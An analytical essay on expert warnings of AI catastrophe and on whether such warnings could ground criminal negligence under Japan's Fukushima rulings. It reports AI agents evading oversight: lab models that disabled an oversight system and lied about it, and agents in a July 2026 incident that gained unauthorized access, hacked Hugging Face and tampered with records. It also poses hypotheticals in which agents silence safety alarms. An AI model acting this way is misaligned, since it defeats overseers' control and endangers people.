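Some put the risk above 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term that could kill most people, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no figure.

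These people worry about systems much more capable than today's. Such a system might pursue a goal that its developers did not intend and treat humans as an obstacle. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that it could spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war. He also said that these fears do not concern current systems, and that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two.

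*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described three conditions for humans to lose control of an AI system: the system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving. It found that some experts thought extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

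The percentages are personal judgments. The Earthquake Research Committee based its 20% on three past earthquakes, but forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A forecaster can still have good reasons to think the danger is serious, but those reasons do not show that 10% is more accurate than 1% or 30%.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why the danger might come soon. It defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

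Their evidence starts with the companies' own reports. According to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI carried out under only general human oversight grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

The authors then ask what would happen if AI did all the research. They model the quality of AI software, A, as growing at this rate:

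dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Better software would provide more or better automated researchers, so the paper assumes that E rises in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Earlier research on three areas of AI had produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of A would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take:

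4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. If r were 0.727, the bottom of one of those intervals, and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow, with each doubling taking about 21% longer than the last. The estimates also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

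The calculation also assumes that researchers never run short of computing power or data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that a single training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time for each cycle, from better AI to better research and back to better AI, quickly shrinks towards zero. Training delays therefore rule out such runaway growth unless training becomes almost instantaneous, but they do not rule out a tenfold acceleration. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

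Chan and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary. They say much less about extinction, which they mention as the extreme result of losing control of AI. For that claim they cite the International AI Safety Report and a 2024 article in *Science*, both with Bengio as first author. The report found experts divided on the point, so the paper adds little evidence that a sharp acceleration in AI progress would kill everyone, though it strengthens the case that such an acceleration could happen.

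Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 out of fear of the same acceleration. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the total reached 1,224 by the next day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Pachocki.

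The signatories asked the American government for help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). This was a narrower request than CNN reported, which was that they had urged the government to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They also said that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up AI development. Many of them presumably know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, so their concern is worth noticing, but their signatures do not let anyone else check the evidence behind it.

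### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Warnings about particular weapons are easier to test. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in, leaving only critical decisions to people.

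It is less clear how much additional harm this has caused. Reported attacks have increased, but better detection could explain part of the rise, and defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Bengio and colleagues also knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish by itself, though that finding was out of date within months.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In one study, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Researchers test whether AI would help people make one by comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet, on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. One such study found that AI without safeguards helped substantially. Earlier studies found little or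 no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

Better evidence will take time to gather because a realistic experiment might itself break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore acted without it in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had no definitive proof that its model was dangerous but could not rule out the possibility. The earthquake committee had similarly included Fukushima because it could not rule out a tsunami earthquake there. The companies decided that their doubt justified filtering the models' answers, but they still released the models.

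### AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Until 2026, most evidence that AI might resist human control came from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Critics could reasonably object that the researchers had invited this behaviour.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to work on tests of hacking ability. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The Los Angeles Times put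 the number of agents involved in the hack at 700. CNN referred to two models, presumably because many agents can run on copies of the same model.

Anthropic also reported three real-world incidents during its own cybersecurity tests that July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during a test in August. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks that month, then resumed under tighter controls.

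The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can work together, leave the environment their developers intended for them and damage an outsider's security without anyone telling them to. It also weakens the argument that monitoring will reliably catch such behaviour before it does harm.

The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. No mass harm followed, and OpenAI could still contain the failure of control. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, and The Next Web reported that they attacked Hugging Face to score higher on a test, which is very different from trying to harm people. Chan and colleagues write that more capable systems might survive outside their developers' computers and resist removal. Nobody can say from a few such cases how often a larger failure would happen or how many people it would hurt.

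### When experts expect advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often appear beside estimates of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, but the two are separate judgments. A person can think powerful AI will be safe or deadly whether they expect it soon or late.

The largest survey of AI researchers covered both subjects. In 2023 it asked 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The research group AI Impacts defined two milestones that sound almost the same, and the respondents' combined forecasts for them were far apart:

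| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help | 2027 | 2047 |
| For every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people | 2037 | 2116 |

An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the dates by which respondents gave these two outcomes a 50% chance are 69 years apart. The respondents did not have one consistent forecast, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The forecasts were also unstable, as the date for doing every task had moved 13 years closer since the survey a year earlier.

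More recent forecasts give earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. That is 14 years before the 2047 date that the conference researchers gave for AI that can do every task. The two surveys asked different people about different milestones, so the gap does not measure how far opinion had moved.

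Chan and colleagues expect an important step somewhat sooner, tentatively concluding that AI could handle research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. They base this on a recent trend in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, entitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Automated research projects, an intelligence explosion and artificial general intelligence are different milestones, so these forecasts do not strictly contradict each other.

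### How likely experts think catastrophe is

For its main question on harm, the AI Impacts survey asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Mantic (2024) reproduces the wording and gives the median answer for "extremely bad" in the 2022 survey as 5%. Other surveys used different questions and very different groups of people:

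| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction | 38 to 51% of them gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| 59 people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Specialists and skilled forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Chance of extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100 | From about 0.0001% (5th percentile) to 37% (95th percentile) |

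The summit's figure is high partly because the respondents were prominent in the study of existential risk and AI safety, and few people choose that work if they think the danger is negligible. The question they answered was also broader than one about extinction alone, because it included outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power.

The conference researchers are a better sample of the field, but expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting its effects on civilisation. Many of them were hopeful as well as worried. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The worried optimists therefore made up about a third of everyone who answered:

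0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

Their answers do not directly support Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates either, because those estimates cover the next ten years and the researchers considered the long run, with no deadline.

In the tournament, the estimate at the 95th percentile was about 400,000 times the one at the 5th, excluding the seven people who answered zero. When informed people differ that widely, the average of their answers describes the group but is weak evidence of how great the danger is. The surveys do show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few campaigners, and that there is no agreed probability.

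### Why other experts reject the warnings

Some critics object to the percentages themselves. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that they were "absolutely unscientific" and that people could still control the situation. Hinton concedes much of this criticism by admitting that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The two differ mainly over whether a rough number is better than none. Abbass also wants governments to regulate AI, despite his objection to the percentages.

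Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. An estimated 10% chance of extinction within ten years is hard to test, because survival until 2036 would not refute it and nobody would be left to confirm it if extinction occurred. But researchers can already test parts of the argument by measuring whether models evade oversight, whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and whether r is above 1. Warnings based on such measurements deserve more weight than a percentage alone.

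Others doubt that AI could do what the warnings describe. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions. He argued that the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That would address the AI's inability to do the work itself, but not Xing's main point, that the biology is unreliable. Researchers have used AI to design a working virus, but only one that infects bacteria, and AI designs often fail in testing.

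Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, does not think large language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that the latest models have achieved general intelligence. If they are right, the most extreme dangers are probably further away. Their objections matter less for cyberattacks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were able to do so whether or not they had general intelligence.

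Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public, and a frightening product can look powerful and valuable. This could explain some of what the companies say, but not why Coxon resigned or why academics such as Russell agree with much of the warning. A company can also have a commercial reason to play down the danger. Meta stands to lose if governments slow AI development, and on the day its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

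There are fewer independent judgments than warnings, because some people contributed to several. Their repeated warnings show that they are serious but are not new evidence that they are right. Bengio, Hinton and Pachocki all co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion. Bengio also signed the 2023 statement and chaired the International AI Safety Report, Hinton advised on that report, and Pachocki signed the July letter. The JSCE survey had a similar weakness, because two of its six seismologists had helped to produce the assessment they were judging.

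## Whether a warning about AI could meet the Fukushima standard

Under the reasoning of the Fukushima rulings, executives who ignored a precise warning about their own AI system could be guilty of negligence if people then died. A general warning of catastrophe would almost certainly not be enough. Much would also depend on which precaution prosecutors argued the company should have taken. They would find it easier to prove that the company should have limited what its system could reach than that it should have withdrawn the system.

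### Six questions drawn from the rulings

The judges' reasons suggest six questions to ask about any warning:

1. Does it identify the event and how it would happen? The Sapporo High Court required the basic part of the causal course, not every step.
2. Does it give positive grounds? The Supreme Court looked for support likely to win general acceptance.
3. How confident are the people who issued it? The committee's own C grades counted against the 2002 assessment.
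4. Do official rules and the practice of other companies reflect it?
5. Did it reach the accused, and what else did they hear about it? The Tokyo High Court considered each executive separately and gave weight to the doubts that staff had passed on.
6. How costly is the precaution, and would it have prevented the deaths?

This list is an analysis of the rulings, and no court has announced it as a test. The Supreme Court did not say that a warning must satisfy every point, and a very strong showing on one could probably make up for a weak showing on another.

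The last question affects all the others, since a cheaper precaution should require less evidence than a shutdown. But if later courts read the Supreme Court's joint decision as requiring a realistic possibility of harm before any precaution is compulsory, even a cheap one would need fairly good evidence.

### The Japanese standards a court could consult

Judges in an AI case would have less legal guidance than the TEPCO trial judges, who could consult nuclear law and its official guidelines. Japan's AI Promotion Act (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025) has 28 articles and no penalties. Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures, and urges them to use the technology actively. The Act names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the risks, but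 not deaths. It gives no official the power to order a company to withdraw a system.

Article 16 could matter more at a trial. It requires the state to analyse cases in which AI used for wrongful purposes or in inappropriate ways has harmed people's rights and interests, and then to give businesses guidance and advice. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, cites press reports suggesting that the government might also name the companies in some cases. If officials had advised a company about a particular danger, its executives could not rely on official silence as the TEPCO executives did.

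The guidance with the highest political backing is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister belongs to it. As One Asia Lawyers Group explains, the guideline asks businesses to do the following, among other things:

- involve senior management in monitoring AI throughout its life cycle
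- identify and counter the risk that people will use AI for crime
- plan in advance how to limit the damage and recover quickly if a system fails.

The guideline is not binding, and it deliberately sets no absolute level of safety.

The internal affairs and economy ministries (総務省・経済産業省) publish more practical guidelines for business, which are also voluntary. The main text covers what businesses should do, and an appendix covers how, according to the ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026). Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, replaced *AI事業者ガイドライン（第 1.1版）* (2025). A court would have to use the edition current when the accused made their decisions.

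The ministries revised the guidelines partly because of AI agents. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) records their advisers' view that more of AI's risks were turning into real incidents as agents spread. When the economy ministry's panel met on 10 February 2026, a participant suggested advising businesses to run agents in separate environments with as few permissions as possible, but was unsure whether such a general security principle belonged in the guidelines. At the panel's 5 March meeting, someone objected that the security section still asked only for measures that were reasonable given the technology of the time, and proposed mentioning isolated environments. A prosecutor could cite these comments as evidence that specialists considered restricted access an ordinary precaution, though a remark at a meeting carries less weight than a published rule.

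The Japan AI Safety Institute (AI セーフティ・インスティテュート) advises on testing. In July 2026 it issued *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第 1.20 版）*, a guide to evaluating AI safety. The AI Promotion Act does not mention the Institute or require anyone to follow its guide. In December 2025, a Liberal Democratic Party panel urged the government to turn the Institute into a body that developers around the world would commission to evaluate their most advanced models before release. Even under that proposal, the Institute would not license the models.

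Voluntary standards can still be evidence of negligence. The courts treated the civil engineers' tsunami method as important evidence of good practice, although it was not binding either. A company that never assessed its system's risks would have failed to do something that all of these standards encourage. But none of them specifies which systems a company should withdraw, so they would do little to help a prosecutor prove that it had to withdraw one.

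Official silence should also reassure executives less than it did in the Fukushima case. The AI Promotion Act sets up nothing like the official supervision of nuclear plants, so the lack of a complaint may only mean that no official has examined the system. Because the ministries surveyed businesses before revising the guidelines, the circularity objection also applies, though less strongly.

### Three invented cases

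Suppose people die in Japan after each of these warnings:

- **General warning.** Hundreds of scientists sign a statement that AI could kill everyone within ten years, and several put the chance at 10%. Executives of a company that runs AI agents read it and change nothing. A year later, one of the agents is cutting costs at a chemical plant when it switches off a gas alarm, and a leak kills eight workers.
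- **Official report.** A government institute reports that agents able to run commands on a network can disrupt hospitals. Its staff gave such agents routine maintenance work on a copy of a hospital network 40 times, and in six runs the agent shut down the patient monitors. The institute has moderate confidence that this could happen in real hospitals and advises keeping agents away from clinical equipment. One operator's executives read the report but leave their agent's access unchanged. Five months later it shuts down the monitors at a hospital, and three patients die.
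- **Notice to one operator.** An engineer tells the director in charge of an agent that manages drug pumps that it has twice silenced an alarm in order to finish a task. Nurses noticed in time. The engineer has reproduced the fault in nine of ten attempts and attaches the records. The director leaves the agent running as before. Two weeks later it silences another alarm, and a patient dies.

The likely answers are:

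| | General warning | Official report | Notice to one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and how it would happen | Not identified | Identified for a class of agents | Identified for this agent |
| Positive grounds | Few that concern this accident | Tests on similar agents | Two incidents and repeated tests |
| Confidence | Experts disagree | Moderate | High |
| Official rules and practice | General principles only | An official report, perhaps followed by others | Little needed |
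| Reached the accused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough to require restricted access? | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Enough to require withdrawal? | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the company cannot restrict access at once |

### Why a general warning would probably fail

Foreseeability depends on a link between what the accused could know and how the victims died, so having heard that AI could kill everyone does not by itself make the deaths of eight people foreseeable. The nurse in the electric scalpel case could work out that current might pass through the patient. The scientists' statement, however, does not mention agents switching off safety equipment, so it would leave the executives with little more than the vague unease that the Sapporo High Court found insufficient.

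The 10% figure would not help much, because it is only a personal judgment. A court that discounted a government committee's forecast because of its low confidence grade would hardly give more weight to a personal judgment.

Official support for the warning would also be too general. In a resolution on the AI bill, the upper house asked the government to promote research on keeping AI in line with human ethics, values and aims. It also asked the government to reduce AI's risks while taking full account of the benefits of adopting it. The request for research shows that legislators took the subject seriously, but it is not an instruction to a company to close a service.

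The warning therefore could not support a duty to withdraw every agent. It would probably not support a duty to restrict access either, because it does not specify which access is dangerous. The prosecution would do better to show what the company knew about its agents and alarms, without raising extinction.

A criminal court could only consider a warning of extinction after a smaller disaster, since extinction would leave nobody to hold a trial. The defence could then always point to a large difference between the warning and what happened, as the TEPCO executives did with the size and direction of the tsunami.

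### Why an official report could require restricted access

The institute's report would be much stronger than the 2002 assessment because it describes a particular failure and rests on experiments that others can repeat. Six failures in 40 runs is a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The agents might fail less often in a real hospital, but the tests would at least prove that the failure can happen.

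The main difficulty is that the report concerns a class of agents. The operator's agent had safeguards the tested agents lacked, and the operator could argue that nothing had marked it out as especially dangerous, just as nothing had marked out JR West's curve. To apply the report to that agent, the court would have to assume that similar systems fail in similar ways, much as the committee assumed that earthquakes like those off Sanriku could also happen off Fukushima.

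However, the operator could check that assumption by running the institute's tests on its own agent, whereas TEPCO could not test the earthquake warning by experiment. If a few days of testing would have resolved the operator's doubt, that doubt would be a poor excuse.

How other organisations responded would also matter. On 3 March 2026 the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about the government's AI guideline. If the ministry circulated the institute's report in the same way and other operators then cut their agents' access, the report would have the official and industry support that the 2002 assessment lacked, which would strengthen the prosecution's case. If all the other operators left their agents connected, the defence would be stronger.

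A duty to restrict the agent's access would probably follow, because the institute had recommended that step, it is inexpensive, and an agent without access to the monitors could not have switched them off. The case for withdrawal is weaker because restricting access would address the danger in the report and still leave the hospital with a useful service. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if the agent needed access to clinical equipment to do its job.

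The result could change if the institute had run no tests, wrote only that it could not rule out disruption to hospitals or power stations, and rated its confidence as low. Its report would closely resemble the 2002 assessment. Such a report would not justify withdrawing agents from a power system that depended on them. It might be enough to require restricted access, depending on how later courts read the Supreme Court's decision.

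### Why a notice about a known fault is the strongest case

The engineer's notice identifies the agent, the fault and the danger to patients. It would not matter much that no official body had issued it, since only the operator had the records. Given the scalpel case, it also would not matter that no patient had died this way before.

The director could have removed the agent's permission to silence alarms, perhaps within hours. If the engineers needed longer, the director could have withdrawn the agent and had nurses manage the pumps until the change was made. Prosecutors could make the restriction their main argument, so they would not have to rest the whole case on a shutdown as the designated attorneys did in the Fukushima trial.

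The director would have a stronger defence if, as in Muto's case, other engineers had given good reasons to distrust the warning. The company's president would be harder to convict if the notice had gone no further than the director, because the TEPCO trial judges let senior executives rely on the responsible department. Developers' own risk reports might show what a president knew. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, 24 organisations had submitted such reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process by December 2025.

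The fault must also have caused the death. A notice about alarms would prove much less if the patient had died because the agent calculated the wrong dose. The High Court required proof of the basic causal link between the missing precaution and the harm, though not of every step leading to the Fukushima accident. The prosecution would have to show that a nurse who heard the alarm would have reached the patient in time.

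### Missing history and repeatable tests

The lack of any past AI catastrophe makes forecasting difficult, but it is not good evidence of safety. If catastrophes happened at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be exp(−rt). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/t. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one catastrophe every three years. Even this assumes that the systems stay the same, but developers keep making them more capable. The uncertainty helps the defence in a criminal trial because the prosecution has the burden of proof.

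Specific failures are different, because engineers can run the same system thousands of times. A test that produces a failure can provide the positive grounds that the committee lacked. Courts could also be less willing to excuse an AI company for not enquiring further. The TEPCO trial judges excused the executives from further enquiries partly because no better evidence existed, whereas an AI company can often produce better evidence within days.

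Tests without a failure prove less than they may seem to. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 clean runs leave open a failure rate of up to about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If an agent carries out 50,000 tasks a year, that would still allow:

50,000 × 0.003 = 150 failures a year

The company would need about 150,000 test runs without a failure to show that it should expect no more than one failure a year. The test tasks would also have to resemble the real ones, and the agent would have to behave the same way in both settings. Executives could reasonably cite failure-free tests in their defence, but those tests would not negate a later report of a real failure.

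### Control over the danger

An AI developer makes the source of the danger and can retrain a system, remove its tools or switch it off, whereas TEPCO could not prevent an earthquake and could only protect the plant or shut it down. The developer's greater control makes it easier to argue that its executives had a duty to act and, in some cases, that acting would have saved lives. For example, an agent with no connection to a drug pump cannot interfere with it, whatever makes the agent go wrong, but a sea wall could fail because the wave was higher than expected or came from another direction.

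That argument works only if the restriction holds. After an escape like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the defence could argue that nobody can prove a tighter restriction would have worked. Developers also lose much of their control when they publish a model for others to download, because they cannot recall the copies.

If a company's own agent causes a death, withdrawing it beforehand would normally have prevented that death. But if the feared disaster could come from any of several competing systems, one company's withdrawal might make little difference. A court would then struggle to find that its executives caused the harm by staying in the market. The TEPCO executives could not have argued that shutting down their plant would make little difference, because no other company could have caused a meltdown there.

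How quickly a precaution can be taken also matters. In the shareholders' case, the Tokyo High Court moved from defences to a shutdown because a breakwater would have taken at least four years to build and a tsunami could come during construction. If engineers can restrict an AI agent in one day, and the danger is the same every day, people are exposed for about 1/1,460 as long. The court's reason for moving to a shutdown is therefore much less convincing for AI, and weaker evidence should be enough to require the restriction.

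### What withdrawal would cost

Withdrawing a chatbot would usually disrupt society much less than closing a nuclear plant. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, but the AI Promotion Act imposes no duty to keep a chatbot running, and most users could turn to another service or do the work themselves. A warning too weak to require closing Fukushima Daiichi might therefore be strong enough to require withdrawing a chatbot, if it met the other requirements.

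General scholarship on negligence supports weighing costs in this way, but scholars disagree about catastrophic risks. In his note on the Supreme Court's decision, Maeda quotes the criminal-law scholar Takuto Yasuda, who argues that the law permits no risk in running a plant where one accident could cause irreparable harm. Yasuda also rejects the idea that criminal law may demand only precautions that keep the business profitable. Maeda replies that the Supreme Court did weigh costs and benefits, even for nuclear power, and notes that Yasuda does not reject all such weighing.

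Neither scholar was writing about AI. Yasuda's argument would be strong against a developer who knew that its system could cause irreparable harm, but it would not help prove that the developer knew. Proving this is the main difficulty with general warnings about AI. His point about profit is easier to apply, because a company's lost revenue should count for little against a serious danger to life.

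The balance could change over time. Maeda argues that Japanese negligence law follows public attitudes. After the war, scholars narrowed it to protect useful activities such as driving, and from the mid-1960s others tried to widen it in response to industrial pollution. Deaths caused by AI could lead the public to expect more of developers, but a court should not apply that expectation to decisions made before it existed.

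Executives could also argue that withdrawing a useful system on thin evidence would go against current public policy. The Act encourages businesses to use AI, and the government's first plan under it, from December 2025, aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The argument is reasonable against a duty to withdraw a system but weak against a duty to restrict its access, since a company can limit what an agent can access and still offer the service.

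How disruptive it is to withdraw the system also depends on how people use it. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability that, according to One Asia Lawyers Group, distinguishes AI that supports human judgment from AI that people rely on to replace it. The distinction is useful here, although the guide does not deal with criminal guilt. If an agent only suggests drug doses, a hospital can manage without it the same day. If it has run the pumps for years and the hospital has cut its staff, sudden withdrawal could endanger patients. The operator might then be required to switch the agent off only on stronger evidence, but it would also have more reason to keep trained staff and a manual system ready.
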